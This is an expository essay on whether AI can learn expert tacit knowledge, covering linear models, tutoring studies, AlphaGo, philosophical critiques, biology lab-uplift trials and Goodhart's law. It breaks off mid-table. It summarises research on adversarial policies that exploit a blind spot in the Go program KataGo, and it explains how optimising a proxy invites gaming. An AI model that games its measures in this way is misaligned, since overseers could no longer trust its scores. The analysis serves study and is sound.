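Dawes also found that the weights in a formula matter little. In 1974, he and Bernard Corrigan showed that a weighted sum could beat the experts even with weights picked at random, provided that each weight had the right sign. This weakens the claim that a model of the judge captures expertise. If random weights do about as well as an expert's own, the model mostly captures which facts she considers and whether each counts for or against. Somebody has to supply this knowledge, but an expert could probably have written it down in an afternoon, and it is far from what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

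Weights matter more when they express what people want. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet. The city cared about how well a bullet would stop an attacker, how badly it would injure him and how much danger it posed to bystanders. Ballistics experts could rate each bullet on these three criteria, but shooting data could not show how much a bystander's safety should count, so the formula weighted the criteria equally. The care home manager has the same difficulty deciding how much the residents' wishes should count.

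### What the formula leaves out

Whether a model of the judge will beat the judge depends on how much the judge knows that a weighted sum cannot express. Psychologists measure this with the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats the judgement and the true outcome as two separate readings of the same set of cues. A statistician fits one weighted sum of the cues to the judgements and another to the outcomes. Each sum leaves something unexplained, and regression guarantees that these leftovers have no linear relation to the cues. A judge can therefore be right in two ways. Her weighted sum can resemble the one for the outcome, or her leftovers can go up and down with the outcome's leftovers. Adding the two contributions gives her accuracy, r:

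r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues, so it measures how well a simple rule can predict the outcome. Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's decisions and the weighted sum fitted to them, so it measures how consistently she behaves as if she were following a simple rule. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it measures how well the judge's implicit weights match those that best predict the outcome. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the decisions that their weighted sums don't account for.

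A model of the judge always applies the same rule, so its Rₛ is 1. The second term is then zero, and the model's accuracy is G·Rₑ.

Suppose that an expert's weights are nearly right (G = 0.9), the environment is moderately predictable (Rₑ = 0.6) and she is fairly consistent (Rₛ = 0.8). Her model scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the part of her judgements that the model doesn't capture is pure noise, C is 0 and she scores 0.54 × 0.8, or about 0.43, so the model should replace her. But if C is 0.5, replacing her would be a bad mistake. The two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second term adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, and she scores about 0.67. She and the model score the same when C is about 0.23.

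So C measures the valid knowledge that a linear rule misses. Part of it may be knowledge of combinations, like the one that alarmed the officer in the quiet house. A weighted sum adds each sign separately, so it cannot represent that heat means something different when the house is silent. Another part may be knowledge of cues that nobody entered into the rule, such as the look of an icy road.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The 2008 journal version counts 249 tasks. On average, the judges scored 0.55 and the models of those judges scored 0.64. The table shows these averages next to Goldberg's typical psychologist and the invented expert.

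| | Invented expert | Goldberg's typical psychologist | Average in Karelaia and Hogarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, match of weights | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Rₑ, predictability of the outcome | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Rₛ, consistency of the judge | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| C, valid knowledge outside the linear rule | 0 or 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.43 or 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

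Even Goldberg's psychologists had some knowledge that their models lacked. Their inconsistency alone would have lowered their accuracy from 0.31 to about 0.24, but this knowledge made up most of the difference.

The average C of 0.05 may understate how much experts know that a simple formula can't express. Most of these tasks took place in laboratories, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted C as zero when an experiment did not report it. C averaged 0.17 among people they classified as experts and 0.03 among novices. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to find and assess the cues themselves, and 0.03 when they read them off a sheet. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find and assess the cues scored 0.62, and judges who received ready-made numbers scored 0.46. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that the first group used information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. The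 models' lead over the judges shrank in these same conditions.

These comparisons are rough. The tasks differ in many ways besides the judges' expertise, and the models' scores are accurate only if the formula would do as well on new cases as on those it was fitted to. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies, objects that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar faults. Later work that made such corrections still found that the models outperformed the judges, and by a wider margin when the outcome was objective.

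A commander or an emergency manager works in conditions that favour a high C. She gathers many of the cues herself, and her most important decisions come in unusual cases, where a rule fitted to ordinary ones is least reliable. But nobody can calculate C without a record of outcomes. Goldberg proposed his method for settings that lack such a record, reasoning that models which outperform experts where outcomes are known will also do so in those settings. At the suicide centre, however, an analyst who sees the psychologist depart from the formula cannot tell whether the psychologist was tired or had heard something in the caller's voice.

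### Letting a language model work out the rules

A weighted sum needs numerical cues, but most expert work is recorded in words. A language model can read these records directly and write down the pattern it finds as advice, which a person can follow or dispute. Cho and her colleagues tested this with mathematics tutors.

They started from 700 real online conversations between tutors and children in the first five grades of American schools, collected by an earlier research team. Each extract ends with a child's mistake. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that Mike has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, told the child it was a good try and awarded a point. The earlier team then asked experienced teachers how they would have replied to the same mistakes. For this one, the teacher suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

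The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a framework with three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as "provide a hint" or "simplify the question". Cho and colleagues used this framework to represent what experts can say about their own work.

For the comparison, they gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 320 of the conversations with the novices' and experts' replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It listed eight steps: the tutor should identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check that the child has understood, and end with praise. They also had GPT-4o write one list without seeing any conversations, and another from the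 conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' framework.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen. GPT-4o also did the main scoring. It rated every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human it sounded, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Replies based on the eight steps scored 0.246 points higher than replies based on the experts' framework, and 0.716 points higher than replies written with no guidance.

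For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 adults for each of five groups through an online platform, excluding teachers and anyone who had tutored mathematics. They dropped participants who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. Each participant read their guidance and three examples, then replied to five mistakes. The researchers measured how far these replies fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake, this time averaging only the ratings for usefulness and caring.

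| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Experts' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's list, written without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's list from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's list from conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.088 |

With the eight steps, the experts' lead effectively disappeared; it was 0.517 points smaller than with the experts' own framework. The list that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the framework, so the records of expert behaviour evidently helped.

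Their contribution is less clear. The largest gain was in the rating for caring, where novices with the eight steps came 0.818 points closer to the experts than novices with the framework. The two groups did not differ reliably on usefulness. GPT-4o's own replies showed the same pattern. Under the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of replies from novices with the steps opened with something like "good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement is only one of many options. Part of the advantage may therefore come from giving people plain instructions instead of a scheme for classifying replies. The experts might have closed some of the gap themselves if asked to write advice for beginners.

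Another comparison in the paper supports this suspicion. Instead of the eight steps, the researchers had GPT-4o follow general tips on correcting students from two university teaching websites. The tips weren't specific to any subject and didn't draw on the conversations, yet the replies scored about as well overall as those based on the eight steps. They scored higher on caring, clearly so for one set of tips, and lower on usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. So GPT-4o does seem to have learned something about teaching mathematics from the expert conversations, but the benefit appears only in this comparison, not in the headline results. When the researchers repeated the test with all 420 available conversations, the list drawn from them also scored higher overall than both sets of tips.

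A model that scores its own work may favour it. To check the ratings, four undergraduates and four doctoral students who had tutored mathematics rated 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. Their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54). Models from two other companies gave broadly similar results when used as scorers. Two newer Claude models reproduced the main findings of the first experiment when they did every step. An older, weaker Claude model did not reproduce them, and with that model the experts' framework worked better than anything the model had extracted.

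The ratings have a deeper problem that a second scorer would not fix, which is that they may not measure how much a reply helps a child. GPT-4o's replies based on the eight steps scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies, which GPT-4o was supposed to learn good tutoring from. GPT-4o's replies may have been better, or a short reply such as the one about drawing cookies may help a child more than its score for warmth suggests. No child read any of the new replies, so we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. The experiments do show that a language model can turn a few hundred examples of expert behaviour into advice that changes how beginners write. It is still unclear whether the model has found the experts' tacit knowledge, as the paper's title implies.

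### Learning from results alone

A program that learns only from experts has little chance of discovering that they are wrong. Researchers could compare learning from experts with learning from results in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players often choose a move because it looks right. For decades, programs based on rules and search played the game poorly.

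DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating people. It used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training one network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57 per cent of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted its numbers to make the winning side's moves more likely. After this it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version that only imitated people. A second network learnt to estimate who would win from any position. During a game, AlphaGo used the networks to decide which lines of play to examine and how good the resulting positions were.

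In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that its own imitation network gave about a one in 10,000 chance of coming from a human, so a system that only imitated human players would almost never have chosen it. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but later admired it.

The next version used no human games at all. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) present in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random moves and knew only the rules. A single network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A search then explores what might follow from the promising moves and arrives at better probabilities, π. The program plays a move according to π and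 continues until the game ends with a result, z. Afterwards the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at foreseeing who will win. The second shrinks as its immediate choice of moves comes to resemble what it would have chosen after a search. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. After three days and almost five million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

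The same team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but lost to AlphaGo Zero at Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, learnt chess and the Japanese game shogi the way AlphaGo Zero had learnt Go, and beat the strongest existing programs at both.

Experts can learn from such a program in turn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's chess network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept patterns that were uncommon in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles built around these patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero would have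 made, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the patterns had no names and the players had to learn them from examples, so it seems that at least some tacit knowledge can pass from a machine to a person without anyone putting it into words.

### How Go programs lose

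In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that had learnt through self-play and was stronger than any human. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games, although it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. This result contradicted what most people had assumed after AlphaGo, that no human would beat a top Go program again.

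Its most effective trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo kept playing as if the ring were safe until it could no longer save it. A competent human player would notice the danger. The trick is simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and beat top programs without a computer's help.

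The likely reason is that a program trained by self-play learns about the positions that arise in its own games. Sensible opponents hardly ever build such rings, so KataGo's training included few games that could correct its assessment of them. Millions of wins did not reveal the error because none of those opponents was trained to exploit it. Even after KataGo trained on games that included the trick, researchers could train a new attacker to beat it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found that none held against newly trained attackers.

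KataGo is still a strong player despite these defeats, and people have blind spots too. But the opponent that beat KataGo was worse than it at almost every other part of Go, unlike the stronger players who have beaten Lee Sedol. Anyone planning to use a program trained this way against a real enemy would have to assume that the enemy will look for a similar weakness, perhaps by practising against a copy of the program.

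### Why this needs a fast and clear score

Go suits learning from results unusually well. The rules determine exactly who has won. A computer can play a whole game in moments, at almost no cost, and a lost game hurts nobody, so the program can make millions of terrible moves while it learns. It needs that much practice because one result at the end of a game of some 200 moves gives it very little information about which moves were good. Go almost perfectly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, which are reliable cues and quick, clear feedback.

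The care home case shows how easily the conditions fail elsewhere. Staying leads to about 16 deaths one night in ten, while moving leads to about one death each time. If a program did not know these odds, it would have to learn from results which policy leads to fewer deaths. Staying would cause no deaths on nine nights out of ten, so it would usually look like the better choice. Because the rare floods make the results vary so much, the program would need to see about 270 nights of each policy before the difference became statistically significant by the usual standard. An emergency manager may face only a few such nights in her career, and she cannot order half of the homes to stay put as an experiment.

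Existing records would not provide a fair comparison either. Managers tend to evacuate the homes in most danger, so a program that simply compared deaths might treat evacuation as a cause of death. The records also show only what happened after the choice the manager made, not what would have happened after the other one.

A developer can build a simulator and let the program practise there, as AlphaZero practised on a simulated board. A simulated chessboard is exactly like a real one, but a flood simulator relies on someone's estimate of how many frail people die on an icy road at night. If the designer based that estimate on daytime transfers, the program will learn to treat the road as safer than it is. It will also minimise whatever the designer counts. If the designer counts only deaths, then however many floods the program practises on, it will learn nothing about how much the residents'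 wishes should matter.

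## Whether some expertise cannot be learned from records

Longer records and better simulators would fix many of the problems with learning from results. For example, a rescue service could time its ambulances on ice and correct the flood simulator. But several philosophers and sociologists have argued that a machine could not learn some of what experts know, however good its records were. Polanyi's claim about tacit knowledge is not enough to show this, because a machine can learn from records of things that nobody put into words. Each of their arguments therefore needs a further premise about machines.

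### Relevance, bodies and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus set out his doubts in 1964, in an article for the RAND Corporation called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and developed them in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. To act well in a real situation, an expert has to pick out the few relevant facts from countless irrelevant ones.
2. People can do this because they have bodies and concerns, so some things already matter to them.
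3. Rules cannot do it, because every rule for spotting relevance needs another rule that says when to apply it.
4. A computer has no body or concerns and can only follow rules.
5. So a computer cannot have an expert's judgement.

Researchers call the difficulty with relevance the frame problem. Suppose a programmer gives the emergency manager's program the rule "if the road is icy, count moving people as more dangerous". The ice is irrelevant if the residents are only going upstairs, and it hardly matters once a lorry has gritted the road. The rule therefore needs a second rule about when it applies, and that rule will have its own exceptions. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* recounts that some AI enthusiasts replied that a programmer could put a second frame around the first, and Dreyfus answered that the computer would then need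 a third. He also thought that programmers who analyse the relevant factors end up behaving like novices. A true expert seems to follow no set method and looks more like someone using common sense.

Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from rules, but his premise that computers can only follow rules is less convincing now. A computer running a neural network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is about ice. The network learns what to respond to from its training, so nobody has to list it. Dreyfus knew of this alternative. In a later article, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two rival research programmes, one that used logic to manipulate symbols and one that used statistics to simulate networks of neurons that learn. The regress of rules is a problem only for the symbolic programme.

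According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Dreyfus may still have been right that nobody can spell out these skills, since engineers train much of a driverless system on examples.

An early reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the more important part of Dreyfus's case was his claim that easy successes would run out as problems became more complex. Dreyfus was attacking the assumption that researchers would eventually solve the problem by doing more of the same. For language models, adding more text and computing power has worked far better than his argument suggested it would.

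The premise about bodies and concerns holds only in a weaker form. A language model has no body or concerns, but it learns from text written by people who did. Someone who writes a report on a winter evacuation mentions the ice and leaves out the colour of the ambulance, so the report reflects her sense of what matters. The sense of relevance a model learns from such records is likely to be least reliable in situations that few people have written about, much as KataGo failed in positions it had rarely encountered.

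Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested something close to this ability in *LabBench*. They took 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps) the records that existed at the time, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The instructions did not point to the evidence that mattered. The two best agents, built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which came from the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they nevertheless had the knowledge they needed.

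Dreyfus would have expected this kind of failure, since the agents knew the facts but did not see that they were relevant. But the evidence is weak. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the company that ran the test had reworked any task that proved too easy, so the scores do not show how often agents get ordinary decisions wrong. The laboratory's own decision also may not always have been the best one.

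### Knowledge that belongs to a community

The sociologist Harry Collins became interested in tacit knowledge while studying how scientists learnt to build a new kind of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book on the subject, he argues that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different kinds of knowledge, which usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them.

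Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what a colleague needs to know. Collins thinks that much of what the laser builders learned from one another was of this sort. People can write it down once somebody asks the right question, and a program that interviews employees may be good at finding it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes scientists could in principle make it explicit. He thinks the physics of cycling can be fully explained, but people cannot compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) objects that such knowledge cannot be written down at any length. If so, better recording tools and faster computers will never make it explicit.

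But a machine can acquire a skill without making it explicit, for example by training on video of cyclists or on a robot's own falls. The paper's own thesis, that the most valuable things language models do are the ones nobody can explain, also suggests that a machine can learn skills nobody can put into writing. Text is still a poor source of somatic knowledge, since no firefighter can describe how a spongy roof feels. Video, motion sensors and physical practice should convey more of it.

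Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can take over a great deal of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but nobody else would count it as a right move. A fire officer's feel for a weak roof is somatic, while his sense of how much danger a crew may fairly face to save an empty building is collective. Collins's case against machines concerns only this collective kind:

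1. Part of what experts know is their community's shared and changing sense of what is acceptable.
2. People acquire this sense, and keep it up to date, only by taking part in the community's life.
3. Machines do not take part in it.
4. So machines cannot acquire it, at least as far as anyone can foresee.

Collins means the qualification seriously. He writes that a genius may come up with a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow, but that nobody will reach one in small steps from present knowledge.

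Collins first made this argument against expert systems. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that in 2018 he extended it to neural networks, which he thought followed precedents well but did not acquire social understanding. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) writes that the newer networks have become startlingly better at handling language and could keep up as human knowledge changes.

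Language belongs to a community, and language models have learnt to use it from text. They have also learnt conventions that few speakers could state, such as how to refuse an invitation without giving offence. So taking part in a community's life cannot be the only way to acquire its standards, unless "acquire" means more than being able to apply them.

Philosophers disagree about what more tacit knowledge could mean. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies, which requires, roughly, that the same internal structure produce a system's behaviour in all the cases to which a piece of knowledge applies. Davies denied that neural networks meet this condition, but Budding argued in 2025 that language models can. On this definition, a researcher would have to examine a model's internal structure to determine whether it has tacit knowledge, because its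 lack of a social life would not settle the question.

Collins's case is stronger where experts settle questions in conversation. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, discuss how gravitational wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper, relying largely on what they had picked up from talking with other experts. A model trained on published work would find a paper that looks much like the others, and might find no sign that specialists do not take it seriously. The same could happen with a military plan that every officer in a headquarters privately thinks is foolish.

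Lowney notes that Collins, too, said computers would never drive in traffic, because he considered it a social skill. A defender could reply that driverless taxis only predict other drivers well enough, without understanding them. That may be true, but it would mean that a machine can do the job without having the knowledge.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, accepts that machines can do a great deal without understanding it. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, he uses "reckoning" for the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel, whether they follow rules or learn from data. He contrasts it with judgement, which the University of Toronto summarises from his 2019 book as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". This is more demanding than deciding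 what to do when no rule settles the matter. Being dispassionate may seem to conflict with having a stake, but a good magistrate has no favourite in a case and still cares whether she gets it right. As premises, Smith's argument is roughly:

1. To judge is to take responsibility for getting the world right and for what one does about it.
2. Only someone with a stake in the world, to whom things matter, can take such responsibility.
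3. Nothing matters to present machines.
4. So present machines reckon but do not judge.

Smith's conclusion is about what judgement is, so no test score could refute it. If a program gave the emergency manager better advice than any of her colleagues for twenty years, Smith could admit every success and still deny that the program had judged anything. For the same reason, his argument gives her no grounds to expect bad advice. People are right to act on a smoke alarm's warning even though the alarm has no stake in the house.

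Conversational Leadership's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence Brian Cantwell Smith (2019)* reproduces a passage in which Smith also predicts that neither deep learning nor any successor yet proposed will lead to genuine intelligence. If genuine intelligence requires a stake in the world by definition, this prediction repeats the earlier claim. To make it a forecast about performance, he would need to add that a system to which nothing matters will make mistakes that other people can detect.

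People with something to lose keep checking whether their understanding of a situation is still correct, and machines may make such mistakes partly because they lack this motive. The officer in the quiet house felt in danger and got his crew out, while a fearless machine might have kept spraying water. But a designer can train a system to stop when its readings contradict its forecasts, without making it afraid. Only experiments can show whether such training works in situations the designer did not anticipate.

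### What nobody wrote down

Another argument is that experts leave much of what they do out of their records, so a machine cannot learn it from them. This argument does not depend on a theory of bodies, communities or commitment. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the example of the small decisions and repairs that scientists make at the bench but never mention in a paper's methods section. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and not from reading the entire internet.

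An option that an expert dismisses at a glance is even less likely to reach the file. The emergency manager may look at the map, see that the back road crosses a low bridge, and never think of it again. Her report will describe the route she chose. The fire officers whom Klein and colleagues interviewed often could not name any alternative to what they had done, so even careful questioning would have recovered little. The argument is then:

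1. A system can learn only from what its records contain.
2. Experts' records leave out much of what guides their decisions.
3. Nobody can work out the missing part from the rest.
4. So a system cannot learn that part of their expertise.

The argument's weak premise is that nobody can work out what the records leave out. Suppose two fire officers both send their crews in through the front door. One saw the back stairs and rejected them because of the smoke, and the other never noticed them. The record of that fire is the same for both. But at a fire with no smoke at the back, the first officer may use the stairs and the second will not. From records of enough fires that differ in the right ways, a program can learn when the first officer uses back stairs, even though he never mentions deciding against them.

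The tutoring study gives this reply some support, because GPT-4o drew useful advice from experts' answers to children without any record of the answers the experts had rejected. Cho and colleagues also found that a few examples were not enough and that the advice improved when the model had more.

Recordings of behaviour can also contain more information than verbal accounts. A helmet camera could record what was in front of the officer when he made his choice, a thermometer could record the heat, and an eye tracker could show that he looked at the back stairs for half a second. Some records are missing only because nobody thought them worth keeping. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, OpenAI notes that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas existing tests use pictures that scientists selected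 for their papers. OpenAI therefore built a test of 100 routine tasks from raw experimental data. Laboratories could also keep records of their failures for training.

These replies depend on having many cases, which a city's fire service can supply. A general who has commanded in one war has made perhaps a few dozen important decisions, each in different circumstances. Filming him would not make up for this, because the decisions that would reveal his reasons are ones he never had to make. The missing-record argument is therefore serious for senior commanders, though it rests on a shortage of cases and not on anything mysterious about expertise.

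### From the written test to the laboratory

Researchers can test some of these claims in biology, because laboratory work is known to rely on skills that people learn at the bench. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains practical questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Even experts answered only 21.1 per cent of the questions correctly on the part that needs no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

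Leading language models score higher than the experts and can also raise novices' scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 27.7 per cent on the test with help from models and 5.1 per cent with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure compared with those who had only the internet.

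If these scores reflected all of a virologist's practical skill, novices with a model should also do much better in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the day from three companies, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The scientists assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

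Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have more than doubled the success rate or slightly lowered it, but a very large benefit is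 unlikely.

Some details of the trial are consistent with the idea that text is a poor way to teach physical skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn clean technique and the look of healthy cells better from a demonstration than from a conversation. But 55 per cent of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the team had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. These beginners learned whatever tacit skill the task requires from videos and practice within eight weeks.

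Bad advice explains some of the failures better than missing hand skills do. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one step done entirely on a computer, choosing materials from a list. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 finally used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

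This figure may overstate the group's manual skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been more able in the laboratory. But the models had often given wrong advice about a problem that requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore give a different result.

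No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026, although Active Site, the non-profit behind the first one, says it is committed to repeating it. AISI has been more optimistic about novices, concluding from internal studies that they "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Without the full results, it is hard to compare this with the trial. Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory, although they use it a great deal, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

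Even a perfect trial of this kind would test only indirectly what a model knows. For a novice to succeed, the model has to know what to do, the novice has to ask the right question, and the model has to put the answer into words. The novice then has to understand the answer, notice if it is wrong and carry it out by hand. The results would not show which of these steps had failed. About 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis, so the model had to rely on a beginner's description of what was in the dish.

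If Polanyi was right, a human expert would face the same difficulty. An experienced virologist who could advise beginners only by typing messages might not have helped them much either, but that would not mean she lacked tacit knowledge. The trial had no group with such an adviser, so we cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the models and how much from having to teach a manual skill in writing. A more direct test would have the model do the work itself, using cameras and robotic arms.

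## Why a measured score can miss what is valuable

Language models do well on written tests of laboratory problems, but in the laboratory trial they gave beginners no clear advantage. A written test score is a proxy, something people measure in place of what they value. Most claims about what AI systems can do are based on proxies, because a computer can mark a test in seconds, while an emergency manager may wait years to learn whether a program's advice was worth taking, or may never learn.

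Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people value once they make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed this out in 1975, in the context of monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them in order to control something. A later version is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

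### How aiming at a proxy spoils it

Suppose the county in the care home example scores evacuation plans with a flood simulator, and better plans usually get better scores. The simulator still makes errors and rates some plans too highly. The plan with the highest score will tend to be one of these, even if nobody cheats and the simulator is right on average. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this selection on noise with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

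A proxy can also fail outside the range where anyone checked it. Perhaps the engineers compared the simulator with real transfers of up to ten residents, in which every extra ambulance saved time. A search for high scores may then favour a plan that sends 40 ambulances down one icy lane, where they would block each other. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are harder to anticipate than noise, because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

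Gaming a measure requires someone who knows what is being measured and wants a good result. If a county ranks care homes by how fast they complete an evacuation drill, a home can improve its time by training its staff. It can also game the measure by holding the drill on an afternoon when its frailest residents are out.

### The best of a hundred plans

The effect of noise can be calculated. Let each plan have a true value V, and let the simulator add an independent error E, so that the score is

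S = V + E

Suppose that V and E both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average plan is worth 0, and about one plan in 44 is worth more than 2. The variances of V and E add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 100 plans is about 2.5 × 1.41, or roughly 3.5.

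Value and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score:

E[V | S = s] = s/2

The winning plan is therefore worth only about 1.8. That is still better than a plan picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average, though somebody who could see the true values would get about 2.5. The county would be wrong to expect 3.5. It can correct this by halving the score, or by scoring the winner again in a way whose error is independent of the first, which would give about 1.8 on average. Running the same simulator again will not help if it repeats its error, as it would if it based its estimate for the icy road on daytime transfers.

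The result changes completely when large errors are more common than large values. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, half of them lie between −1 and 1, but about three in 100 are above 10. Almost no plan is worth as much as 5, so a very high score nearly always comes from a large error.

| Type of error | Number of plans | Winner's typical score | Winner's average value |
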